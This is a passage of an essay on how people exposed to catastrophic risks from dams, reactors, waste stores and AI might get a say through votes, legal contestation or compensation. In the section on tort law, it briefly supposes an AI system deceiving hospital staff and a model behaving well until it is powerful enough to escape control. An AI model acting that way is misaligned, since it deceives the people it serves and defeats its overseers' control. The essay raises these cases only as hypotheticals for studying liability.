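The voting threshold should depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do, not just on whether the decision is irreversible. If wrongly building something would do each person four units of harm and wrongly refusing it would do one, the formula gives a threshold of 80%. If wrongly refusing it would do two units, the threshold is 67%. For an urgently needed flood barrier, where wrongly refusing could be four times as bad as wrongly building, it is only 20%. Weitzman accepts that in some circumstances,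 such as a climate emergency, too little geoengineering could also be more dangerous than too much.

A supermajority requirement is easy to defend for a project that could kill a large part of humanity and can safely wait, because wrongly approving it would do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. But the requirement protects only minorities large enough to block a decision. If approval takes at least 80% of the vote, a project can pass even when the 20 people out of 100 who are certain to bear the worst of the danger all vote against it.

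## What does a right to contest add?

The twenty people in the last example were too few to block the project, but they could still protect themselves if they had a right to contest it before an independent body. The reviewers would ask whether the decision can be justified, and the 80 votes in its favour wouldn't be enough to show that it can.

### Authors and editors

The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of democracy around the right to contest. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he compares elected representatives to authors, who write policy in the people's name, and individual citizens to editors, who can challenge what the authors write.

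Elections and contestation guard against different mistakes. Parties that compete for votes have a reason to look for policies that would serve the public, so elections help a society avoid missing good ideas. Elections are worse at keeping out bad policies, because a majority can vote for its own interests and insiders with money or office can advance theirs without public notice. Contestation is supposed to keep out both kinds of bad policy.

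Pettit describes three ways an editor controls a newspaper. An editor can reject or rewrite an article. Writers who expect objections may change their work before submitting it. An editor who prints an article untouched is still partly responsible for it, having had the power to stop it. Residents below a planned dam could likewise win a case against it, get a thicker wall because the engineers expect a challenge, or leave the plan alone because they have no objection.

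The last kind of control is easy to fake, since villagers may stay silent just because they can't afford a lawyer. But Pettit's definition excludes this case, because under it people control a decision only if it would have been different had their views been different.

A right to contest is meant to prevent domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. A dam company with a perfect safety record still dominates the people downstream if nobody could stop it from cutting maintenance. If the residents can contest its decisions, the company has to be able to justify them to someone it doesn't control. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares three ways of basing a state's legitimacy on its people's will and concludes that only popular control protects individuals from domination.

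A right to contest is weaker than a veto because the challenger can start a review but the reviewers decide the outcome. Pettit traces the idea to republican Rome, where officials called tribunes could veto proposals on behalf of the common people. In the modern version that Pettit (2002) describes in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, citizens can only "trigger an impartial, effective adjudication".

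They also need an argument that everyone in the society accepts as relevant, such as "This will make life hard for those of us who live in the countryside" rather than "I want a bigger share of the profit." The resident who would lose one unit from a factory and demands 301 for signing would therefore have little to tell a tribunal, but would still have some bargaining power. If a challenge halts the project for a year and costs the company 50 units, the company might pay almost that much to end even a hopeless challenge.

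In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit rejects the objection that spreading power creates so many veto points that government cannot act. Whether a right to contest would cause this problem depends a lot on whether reviewers can dismiss weak challenges quickly.

### Reopening the argument

The philosopher Cristina Lafont defends legal challenges for a different reason. *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains that, on her account, courts that can review laws guarantee citizens a right to reopen public debate on a contested law, which ordinary politics can't do. Citizens then debate not only whether the law is wise but also whether it is compatible with treating everyone as free and equal.

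A right to contest is valuable to a permanent minority. If sixty people always outvote the same forty, the sixty can ignore every complaint by pointing to the result. A constitutional challenge forces them to give a better answer than that, even if only one of the forty brings it.

But many disputes about danger aren't constitutional. Whether a dam's wall should be two metres thicker looks like an engineering question, although it may decide whether a village survives. Pettit's scheme is better suited to such disputes because it includes tribunals and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) as well as courts. Reopening the debate also doesn't protect the village if the company keeps building during the dispute.

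### What makes the right effective

A right to contest has to work at every step:

1. People receive notice of the decision before it takes effect.
2. They can get the information they need to challenge it, such as safety studies. In *Democracy what why how* (2025), Pettit makes freedom of information a precondition of contestation and expects officials to explain their decisions publicly.
3. They have standing, which is the legal right to bring a case.
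4. The forum is independent of whoever made the decision.
5. The forum can suspend the project while it considers the case.
6. The challengers have enough time to prepare, and the forum has enough time to decide.

A failure at one step can make the others useless. If each of the six steps independently has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all six work is 26%.

The power to suspend matters most when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a court needs two years to decide a case and a company needs one year to flood a valley. Without a suspension, even residents who are certain to win will get their judgment after their homes are under water, when the court may award them money but can't restore the valley.

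Suspending a good project also has a cost. Let *p* be the chance that the challenge is right, *L* the loss if a bad project goes ahead, and *D* the cost of delaying a good one. Suspension reduces the expected loss if:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

The American judge Richard Posner used a similar formula in 1986 for temporary court orders. If wrongly flooding the valley would do 1,000 units of harm and delaying a good dam would do 20, the court should suspend the project whenever the challenge has more than about a 2% chance of being right.

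The same arithmetic causes trouble when someone alleges that a project will destroy the world, because the loss is so large that almost any probability justifies a suspension. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then stop any project. Suspending a project automatically after every challenge would be worse. If 1,000 opponents filed challenges one after another, and each stopped work for a month, the project would be on hold for 83 years. The forum therefore needs to hear similar challenges together and require some minimum of evidence.

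### The end of the world in a Hawaiian court

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start one of two other runaway processes. CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, had a safety review that found no basis for concern. Sancho and Wagner argued that US agencies that had helped pay for the machine should first have studied its environmental impact.

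In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without ruling on standing. The law the plaintiffs relied on covers only "major Federal actions", and the United States had paid $531 million of the Large Hadron Collider's $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%, and had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor agreed that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but thought it belonged in the political process. That process gave American voters little influence over the collider, because their government had no vote at CERN.

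Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a win would probably remedy. In *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the judges found that Wagner had shown none of these. Wagner had shown at most that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and a speculative fear is not an injury. The law requires a credible threat, and the judges didn't lower that requirement even though the feared harm was so large. They added that the US government didn't control the collider, and that a ruling against the government would have no effect on CERN, which wasn't a party to the case.

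It is reasonable to require plaintiffs to show a credible threat. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *But the World Might Explode* called the suit an attempted "judicial veto" of valuable research, and without some test of evidence it could have become one. But the other two grounds would have defeated Wagner even if his evidence had been excellent. They leave people with little protection in their own courts when a foreign organisation creates a real danger.

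The courts were also slow. CERN sent the first beam around the collider on 10 September 2008, sixteen days before Gillmor's ruling, and began high-energy collisions in March 2010, five months before the appeal ruling. If the danger had been real, a victory in court might have come too late to prevent the harm.

Better evidence of harm may not be enough in American courts. In the Ninth Circuit's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026), children and young adults challenged three presidential orders on energy policy because of their effects on the climate. The judges rejected the case because federal agencies might have taken the same actions without the orders, and because a court couldn't supervise all of energy policy. They also held that declaring the orders unlawful would be unlikely to reduce the harm. They didn't decide whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury. Two months earlier, Adler (2026),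 in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reported that the same court had found that another group of young plaintiffs met none of the three requirements for standing, which are an injury, a causal link to the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court ruling would remedy the injury.

### An association wins where its members fail

Four Swiss women in their eighties, whose health problems got worse in heatwaves, argued that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. They sued together with their association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, which has more than 2,000 members, all older women. A Swiss court rejected their case partly because climate change affects other people too.

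In the European Court of Human Rights' *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the four women who sued individually lost, but their association won. An individual had to show both intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection, a threshold the court called "especially high". The association had to be lawfully established, dedicated to defending people's rights against the threats of climate change, and genuinely representative, but it didn't have to show that any of its members could have sued alone.

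The judges didn't want an easier test for individuals because climate change may affect everyone, and almost anybody in Europe could then have challenged general policy, which the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't allow. But they also wanted somebody to be able to sue, so that obvious government failures wouldn't escape review. They worried that politicians would favour short-term interests over future generations, who have no part in today's decisions, and thought this strengthened the case for judicial review.

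Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, contrasts the high bar for individuals with the mostly formal tests for the association. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* goes further and argues that the ruling effectively excludes individuals. The all-affected principle would suggest that a danger to everyone gives everyone a claim, but here it made each person's claim harder to bring.

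The association won, but slowly. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the judges found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. It had missed past emissions targets and had not set a quantified limit, such as a carbon budget. The judges left Switzerland to choose the specific measures it would take, supervised by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. By then, more than seven years had passed since the women's first request to the Swiss authorities, and the eldest of the four had died.

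A late ruling can still prevent some climate damage, because warming builds up over decades, but it would be useless against a sudden catastrophe. The court normally acts only after a violation has occurred, and after human extinction nobody could bring a case. It accepts claims about future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances, with convincing evidence that the applicant will personally be affected.

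National borders also limit the right to contest. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* records that on the same day the judges rejected a complaint against Portugal and 32 other states. The complaint failed against the other states because the judges found no grounds for extending those states' jurisdiction to the applicants, and against Portugal because the applicants hadn't tried the Portuguese courts first.

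### Duties without an order

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The court answered in July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) sets out duties to prevent significant harm to the climate system and to cooperate with other states. The standard of care is demanding and can include assessing risks and consulting others. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025) adds that people harmed by climate change may be entitled to reparations.

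The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe these obligations to the international community as a whole. A state may therefore have standing to object to a breach without showing that it has suffered more than others, but the opinion gives individuals no such right.

An advisory opinion doesn't bind states, although the treaties and customary law it interprets do. The judges discussed the consequences of breaking the law in general terms and didn't rule on any particular state, so the opinion alone doesn't require anyone to close a power station. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* describes it as guidance for future legal action. A government planning a coal mine now has a better idea of the arguments it may face, and might change its plans in advance, as Pettit's cautious writers do. But if it goes ahead anyway, its opponents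 have to bring another case in a court that can stop the mine.

### Can judges do this well?

Judges are rarely experts on dams or particle physics, so they can make mistakes. Suppose 5 of every 100 projects are dangerous, opponents challenge all 100, and judges reach the right answer 80% of the time. They will stop four of the five dangerous projects and 19 of the 95 safe ones, so most of the projects they stop will be safe. Allowing challenges is still worthwhile if letting a dangerous project through is more than 4.75 times as bad as stopping a safe one (19 divided by 4). Catastrophic dangers easily meet that condition, though lesser harms such as road noise may not.

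Judges can also rely on other people's expertise. In the Swiss case they used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments. A new technology may have no equivalent body, and the main safety review of the collider came from CERN's own assessment group. A court could still ask whether independent experts had examined the risk and whether the developer had responded to them. If not, it could suspend the project until both had happened, without deciding the scientific question.

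Another objection is that judges are unelected. In *Lighthiser*, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier ruling that called the courts the "unelected and politically unaccountable branch". Pettit thinks reviewers need to be independent of elections, because politicians can't impartially judge challenges to their own laws. He thinks democracy should make government follow reasons that the public accepts as relevant. He concedes that giving power to unelected bodies does compromise democracy if democracy means carrying out the people's collective will.

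A court could reduce the conflict by suspending a project and sending it back to elected representatives, who would have to give better reasons before approving it again. This leaves the final decision with them but protects the minority less, because the representatives of the sixty could write a more careful explanation and then approve the same waste store.

In practice, the most serious objection to contestation is probably that it favours organised litigants. Companies can contest decisions too, and their ability to sue may be one reason American financial regulators pay more attention to their comments. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged that climate cases take a lot of money and coordination, and gave this as one reason to let associations bring them. That helps people who already have a capable association, but not a scattered population that has never organised. The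 court awarded the Swiss association €80,000 for its costs, but only after the association had won. A group with a one in five chance of winning would have to find the money first and would probably never get it back.

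## Can compensation take the place of a say?

Compensation avoids some problems with votes and vetoes. Nobody has to draw up a list of voters, and no single person can block a useful project. When a decision affects people in many countries, paying those it harms may also be the most a government will agree to.

Goodin turned to compensation for roughly this reason. In his 2007 essay, he would give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything, but he accepts that this won't happen soon. A reader's notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021) describe two substitutes. A country could keep its own electorate but give up the power to decide matters that affect outsiders. Or it could keep that power, and international law would entitle outsiders to compensation for what it did to them.

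Both substitutes leave the electorate unchanged and reduce the effects of its decisions on outsiders. If a country floods a neighbour's fields and pays the full value of the crops, the farmers end up about as well off as before, so they have less reason to demand a vote in that country's elections. The argument is weaker if the flood also kills someone.

Compensation was only Goodin's fallback. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, pointed out that Britain's Reform Acts, which widened the right to vote, came very late in the country's democratisation, after limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding rulers to account. A right to claim damages from a foreign government could be a similar early step. Goodin's more recent proposal, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, returns to votes. It notes that markets also let people take account of one another's wishes without a joint decision, but that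 people need a fair number of joint decisions to set up markets and correct their failures. The same is true of compensation, because someone has to decide who can claim and for which losses. If the country that builds the dam writes those rules alone, the farmers downstream have no say over either the dam or their compensation.

### May people do anything they can pay for?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that people should not be free to violate one another's rights even if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. If anyone could break a stranger's arm and pay for it, people would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would have no injury to claim for. People who live below a badly built dam likewise live in fear, with no injury to claim for, every year that the dam holds.

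Nozick's other objection is that full compensation gives the victim none of the gain. In the earlier factory example, the company would keep the whole surplus of 300 units. If it had needed the residents' agreement, they could have bargained for a share.

Nozick argues that people who forbid a risky act sometimes have to compensate the person they stop. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. Other people may ban the driver from the road, but driving is a normal part of life and this driver may never have hurt anyone, so they should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

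Nozick uses the same principle to defend the state. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he argues that people who enforce their own rights expose everyone nearby to open conflict, so the dominant protection agency may stop them but must then compensate the people it stops. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that this defence fails at every step. Even if it does, the principle might still be right about drivers.

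It is unclear what the principle would imply for a ban on building frontier AI. Very few people build such models, and people don't need to build them to live an ordinary life, so the companies seem to have a weaker claim than the driver. But the companies may reasonably say that they aren't playing Russian roulette, because their product is useful and the danger is disputed. Sick people who might have benefited from a new drug have a more sympathetic complaint, although they weren't imposing the risk.

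### Buying a right and taking it

Lawyers have a standard way to distinguish a sale from a forced payment. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) describe three ways the law can protect a right.

| Protection | How someone else can get the right | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Property rule | By persuading the holder to sell | The holder, by agreement with the buyer |
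| Liability rule | By taking it and paying | A court or another official body |
| Inalienability | Not by purchase, even if the holder wants to sell | Nobody |

The law can protect a single thing, such as a house, in all three ways. A neighbour who wants the house must persuade its owner to sell. The government can take it for a road and pay its officially assessed value. If the owner is too drunk to understand the deal, the law won't allow the sale.

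Calabresi and Melamed explain the attraction of a liability rule with an imaginary tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn it into a park, or $10 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but any owner can hold out for more, and any resident can pretend not to want a park and let the others pay. Under a liability rule, the town can take the land for $8,000 a parcel, and the park gets built.

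A personal veto over risk is a property rule for safety, so a company would have to negotiate with everyone it exposes to the risk. Under a liability rule, the company could impose the risk first and pay damages later. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that such forced transfers can move a right to whoever values it most, as a market would. This works only if the court's estimate of the right's value is roughly correct. If a court awards $8,000 for land that the owner would not have sold for less than $20,000, because their parents are buried there, the owner loses $12,000.

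According to Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, property rules suit rights that are hard to value in advance but easy to negotiate over, while liability rules suit rights that are easier to value but hard to negotiate over. Catastrophic risk is hard both to value and to negotiate over, because courts have no reliable way to price the end of the world and a company can't bargain with 8 billion people.

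The case for banning the sale of this right is also stronger here than usual. Someone who sells a kidney mainly endangers themselves, but someone who sells their consent to a risk of extinction helps impose that risk on their children and on neighbours who refused the money. Like a ban on selling vetoes, though, this ban would also stop deals that everyone wanted.

### When the money isn't there

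Compensation after a catastrophe is possible only if someone survives to pay it and someone else to receive it. A court can order payment to a dead person's family, though this does nothing for the person who died. After human extinction, there would be no family to receive payment, no court to order it and no company to make it.

In a smaller disaster the payer may run out of money. Economists call such a payer judgment-proof, and it has less reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a project with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $50 billion, but the company's is only $5 billion, because it can't lose more than it has. If removing the risk completely would cost $10 billion, the company would expect to save money by not doing so.

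The United States has limited by law what the nuclear industry would have to pay for an accident. In the 1950s, insurers would cover only a small part of the damage a reactor accident might do, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more cover. So in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for one accident at $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million of that. Today each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion.

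If an accident did $160 billion of damage, this fund would cover a tenth of it. The act commits Congress to look for further ways to compensate the victims, but a future Congress would decide how much to pay. Compensation after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has cost tens of billions of dollars. Japanese law put no cap on the owner's liability, but the owner couldn't pay that much, and the state had to rescue it.

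The American scheme helps victims in some ways. After a serious accident, they don't have to prove that the operator was negligent, and the money comes from the whole industry, so they can still be paid if one company goes bankrupt. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers quickly began paying the living expenses of families who had left the area.

The cap also took away some influence that people near a reactor would otherwise have had. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near two planned plants challenged it. The Supreme Court accepted a finding that the plants would probably not be completed without the act, but upheld the cap as a reasonable substitute for ordinary claims. The prospect of a bill for all the harm can stop a company from building, as in the 100-person project, but a company with capped liability can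 ignore any harm above the limit. (International agreements on nuclear accidents and other hazards also set rules for who bears the loss.)

### The price of a 1% risk

Paying people before the outcome is known avoids the problem that the dead can't collect compensation. It also shows how much those creating a catastrophic risk would owe if they had to pay for it.

Economists often value a small reduction in the risk of death by looking at what people accept for small increases. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for each expected death. A figure of about $10 million is common in rich countries. At that value, a 1% chance of death costs:

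0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

For 8 billion people, the total is $800 trillion. The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so the payment would equal nearly seven years of global output.

Most people are much poorer than the workers in those studies, and poorer people accept less money for a given risk. At $1 million per life, the payment falls to $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in total, which is still two thirds of the world's annual output. A company able to raise $1 trillion could then afford to impose a risk of about 1 in 8,000, compared with 1 in 80,000 at $10 million per life.

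The company might prefer to value each life by local income, which would make it cheaper to endanger poor people than rich ones. This would only lower the company's bill if the risk were worldwide, but for a waste store it would also give the company a reason to build in a poor district.

These totals don't mean much as sums of money. The company couldn't pay the world seven years of output, because it would have to raise the money from the same people it was paying. The arithmetic also treats a 1% risk as 100 times worse than a 1 in 10,000 risk. Compensation probably has to rise faster than the risk does, since hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of death for $5 million. And the wage studies cover the death of one worker, whose family survives and inherits. They don't measure what people would want for a danger that also threatens everyone they might leave the money to, and they leave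 out future generations.

Other omitted factors would lower the price. The calculation ignores the project's benefits, and some people would accept the risk without payment if success might cure their disease. Like a voting weight, the price also depends on whose estimate of the risk officials believe.

The calculation does show that a company that imposes a risk of this size without paying leaves other people with an enormous cost. But even if it paid $100,000 to everyone alive, someone else would have chosen the amount for them. Some would gladly have taken less, and others would have refused any amount.

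### Why money turned Swiss residents against nuclear waste

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of an area in central Switzerland where a nuclear waste store might go. Asked whether they would vote to accept the store in their community, 50.8% said yes. When the same people were asked to imagine that the Swiss parliament had also decided to pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to 24.6%. Their paper, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), also reports a second sample. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), support among the 206 residents in that sample fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

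The size of the payment made no clear difference. Interviewers offered each person 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs a year. When they raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee attribute the drop to motivation crowding, in which a payment weakens people's existing reasons for doing something. Many residents expected the store to harm them but thought that somebody had to take the waste. Once they were offered money, they no longer saw accepting the store as a civic duty.

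*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) argues that a payment attracts some people but can make others feel controlled, or feel that their good motives are being ignored. Whether support rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. For example, if 50 of 100 residents would accept the waste out of duty, and a payment puts off 35 of them while attracting 10 others, support falls to 25. Once the sense of duty has gone, a larger payment should attract more people. The Swiss survey found no such rise, so this explanation needs an extra assumption, perhaps that those who still refused wouldn't have accepted any realistic sum.

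Psychologists disagree about how common the effect is. Two 1990s reviews of laboratory experiments called it largely a myth. Frey and Jegen reject this, citing a later review of 97 experimental effects, which found that tangible rewards reliably reduced people's interest in tasks they already enjoyed. It found no such effect for dull tasks, where people had no interest to lose. People don't accept a nuclear waste site because they enjoy living near one, so these experiments support the Swiss result only if payment weakens a sense of duty in the same way as it weakens enjoyment.

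People might also take a payment as a warning. *Informative inducement* describes three experiments in which people considered joining research studies that might be risky. Higher payments made the studies seem more dangerous and led people to spend longer reading about the risks, but still made them more willing to take part. By contrast, very few of the Swiss respondents thought a larger payment meant greater danger.

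A third possibility is that people refused the first offer in the hope of a better one. Almost nobody accepted the better offer when it came, so haggling probably explains little of the drop, although someone bargaining hard could have refused both offers.

The same people also answered all the survey's questions in a fixed order. Someone who has just agreed to take the waste for nothing may find it odd, or a little insulting, to be asked about money a minute later. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues used a randomised choice experiment and got a result more favourable to compensation. People were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant having a waste store nearby, but economic incentives reduced this reluctance. The experiment was about nuclear power in general, whereas the Swiss residents were considering a store in their own community, so both results could be right.

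The Swiss survey didn't test whether money can replace a say, though people sometimes cite it to argue that it can't. The residents were saying how they would vote, so the payment came on top of a vote. People without a vote might have been more eager for the money, or angrier about the offer. The survey does show that a developer can't assume payment will make a risk more acceptable.

### A share of the gains

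People exposed to the risk from advanced AI could receive a share of the earnings. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a company could promise to distribute any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year, to all of humanity. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, presents a universal share of the benefits partly as compensation for the risk everyone has to bear.

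Paying people a share of the new wealth a project creates would avoid an upfront bill too large to pay. People would get nothing if the project killed them, so the share has to be a little larger than an advance payment. Someone who would accept $10,000 in advance for a 1% risk of death should want about $10,100 if they get paid only in the other 99% of cases.

Whether the share could be that large depends on how much AI enriches the world. A trillion dollars a year divided among 8 billion people is $125 each, which would take 80 years to add up to $10,000. But if AI made the world economy ten times larger and everyone split a tenth of the increase equally, each person would get about $13,500 a year, enough to pay even the $100,000 price in less than eight years.

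Sharing the gains could also make a developer more careful. A founder who would gain 100 units from success and lose 200 from disaster benefits on average if the risk of disaster is below one third. If half the gain goes to the public, that threshold falls to one fifth. This gives the exposed population a small influence on the decision, even though no one has asked what it wants.

However, the payment is due when the developer may have become extraordinarily powerful. A court that could enforce the promise against an ordinary company might not be able to do so against one that controlled a superintelligence. People would have more protection if they owned their shares before the launch, or if a government collected the money as a tax. Neither would help someone who objects to the gamble itself, like the passenger whose driver jumps the bridge and hands out $10,000 on the other side.

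### Damages for the disaster that didn't happen

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil starts from the fact that no court can collect damages after an AI catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes collecting them earlier, in cases over smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, even if the company had not been malicious or reckless. The extra sum would reflect the uninsurable risk, the chance of harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it.

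Suppose, as a simplified example, that an AI system has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion and the expected loss $800 million. If the system is likely to cause two smaller accidents that reveal the same fault, each would carry half of that expected loss, $400 million, in punitive damages. A hospital that lost $5 million when the system deceived its staff could then win $405 million. The company would expect to pay for the catastrophic risk before any catastrophe happened, which gives it a reason to fix the fault.

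Weil wants the largest penalties for accidents that could have been prevented by measures that also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a company could prevent small accidents with a quick patch that left the larger danger in place, a penalty for every accident would mostly encourage such patches. Courts would have to judge whether the preventive measures would also have reduced the larger risk, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. There may also be no smaller accident to sue over, for example if an AI model behaved well until it was powerful enough to escape control.

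American courts might also refuse to award such sums. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages ten or more times the size of ordinary damages would seldom be constitutional. In the hospital's case, they would be 80 times as large, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation or a court willing to count the harm that might have happened.

If the risk is large enough, nobody could pay the penalty. The penalty for each of the two accidents would be $40 billion if the chance of extinction were 1 in a million, and $400 trillion if it were 1%. Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, to keep them from taking risks they couldn't pay for. If no insurer would cover a system, its developer couldn't release it.

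These rules are meant to deter companies, and they pay very few of the people at risk. The hospital would collect $405 million, while the billions of people whose possible deaths determined the size of the award would get only a safer system. Insurers would have far more control than those people, because they could stop a release by refusing cover.

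## What have the rules for other dangerous projects given the people exposed?

Governments have already had to choose among these ways of giving people a say over dams, reactors and waste stores. Much of the international law they use goes back to a dispute over a mountain lake.

### Lake Lanoux

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, but its water flowed into the River Carol and on into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France's state electricity company wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and send the water towards the Atlantic to generate power. A tunnel would carry an equal amount of water from another river into the Carol upstream of the Spanish border.

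Spain argued that France could not divert the water without its agreement. The same amount of water would still reach Spain, so much of the complaint was about control. The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) records Spain's objections that the flow would depend on the will of one country instead of on nature, and that France would be physically able to cut it off. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination, because the complaint holds even if France never cuts off the flow.

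The five arbitrators ruled for France. If France needed Spain's agreement, they reasoned, Spain could stop it from acting on its own territory, however arbitrary the objection, and this amounted to a "right of veto". They required clear evidence for so serious a restriction and found none in the 1866 border treaties or in general practice. States drafting a 1923 convention on hydropower had considered such a rule and dropped it. The arbitrators also refused to presume that France would use the taps in bad faith, and pointed out that cutting the flow would dry out French farms too and invite reprisals. They added that states had not so far needed a neighbour's permission to own things that could threaten that neighbour.

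France still had to notify Spain, and it couldn't skip this step by declaring the project harmless, since each state is the judge of its own interests. It also had to consider every Spanish interest the works might affect, including those no legal right protected, and try to satisfy them as far as its own plans allowed. A state that broke off talks without justification, or systematically ignored the other side's proposals, could be in breach.

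The arbitrators thought France had done enough, because its offers had improved so much. It had first offered money for the lost water, then the return of some of it, and in 1954 the return of all of it. In 1956 it offered to return more during the irrigation season and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain rejected any diversion, so it wouldn't discuss this last offer.

Spain therefore got a much better project without a veto, although its objections may not have been the only reason. The electricity company had itself suggested in 1950 that all the water be returned, before the French government agreed to it. A duty to negotiate is also weak protection once building starts. France had largely finished the works by the time of the award, though it had not yet diverted any water.

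The award is weaker authority against vetoes than it looks, because the arbitrators didn't have to decide what happens when a project would seriously harm the country downstream. They found that Spain would lose no water, and noted that it had not clearly alleged an abnormal risk. They might have ruled differently if engineers had expected the dam to burst and flood a Spanish town.

### Rules for every hazardous project

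The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) nevertheless extended the refusal of a veto to much worse dangers. The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles cover lawful activities that risk significant physical harm across a border, including those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The procedure has five steps:

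1. The state of origin, where the project would stand, assesses the possible harm to other countries.
2. If it finds a significant risk, it notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the technical information.
3. It waits up to six months for their reply before deciding.
4. If any of the states asks, they consult one another and look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. They consider, for example, how large the risk is, how valuable the project is and whether it could go somewhere else.
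5. If they can't agree, the state of origin may go ahead, but must still take the other states' interests into account.

In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that it included the last step because the affected states would in effect have a veto if failed talks stopped the project.

The six-month wait gives other governments time to reply, but it is short for an independent safety study. A state that receives no notice can demand talks and, while they last, ask the state of origin to suspend the activity for a reasonable period "where appropriate". If the two states can't agree within six months on how to settle their dispute, either can insist on a fact-finding commission. But they only have to consider its findings in good faith. The commission can't suspend or overturn a decision, and a right to contest needs a body with that power to be effective.

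People at risk get less than their governments do. States must inform them and find out their views, and may not turn foreigners away from their courts for being foreign. But a state may withhold information that is vital to its security or would reveal industrial secrets, which could include much of what people need to know about a new technology.

The articles are not a treaty. The commission recommended one, according to the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), but the Assembly only took note of the articles. Some of the duties still bind states. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice held that general international law requires states to assess industrial projects that may do significant harm across a border.

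*Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), by the commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, describes a gap in what the rules cover. In 1996 the commission considered including harm to the global commons (areas such as the high seas that belong to no state). It decided that such harm didn't fit the topic unless it also did measurable damage to people, property or resources in a particular country.

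Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), the operator of a hazardous activity should compensate foreign victims promptly, without their having to prove that it was at fault, and should carry insurance or other financial security. If that isn't enough, the state of origin should make sure more money is available. This would help with the earlier problem of a company worth $500 billion that does $5 trillion of damage. But the remaining $4.5 trillion is more than almost any government collects in a year, and the principles are only recommendations.

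### Espoo and Aarhus

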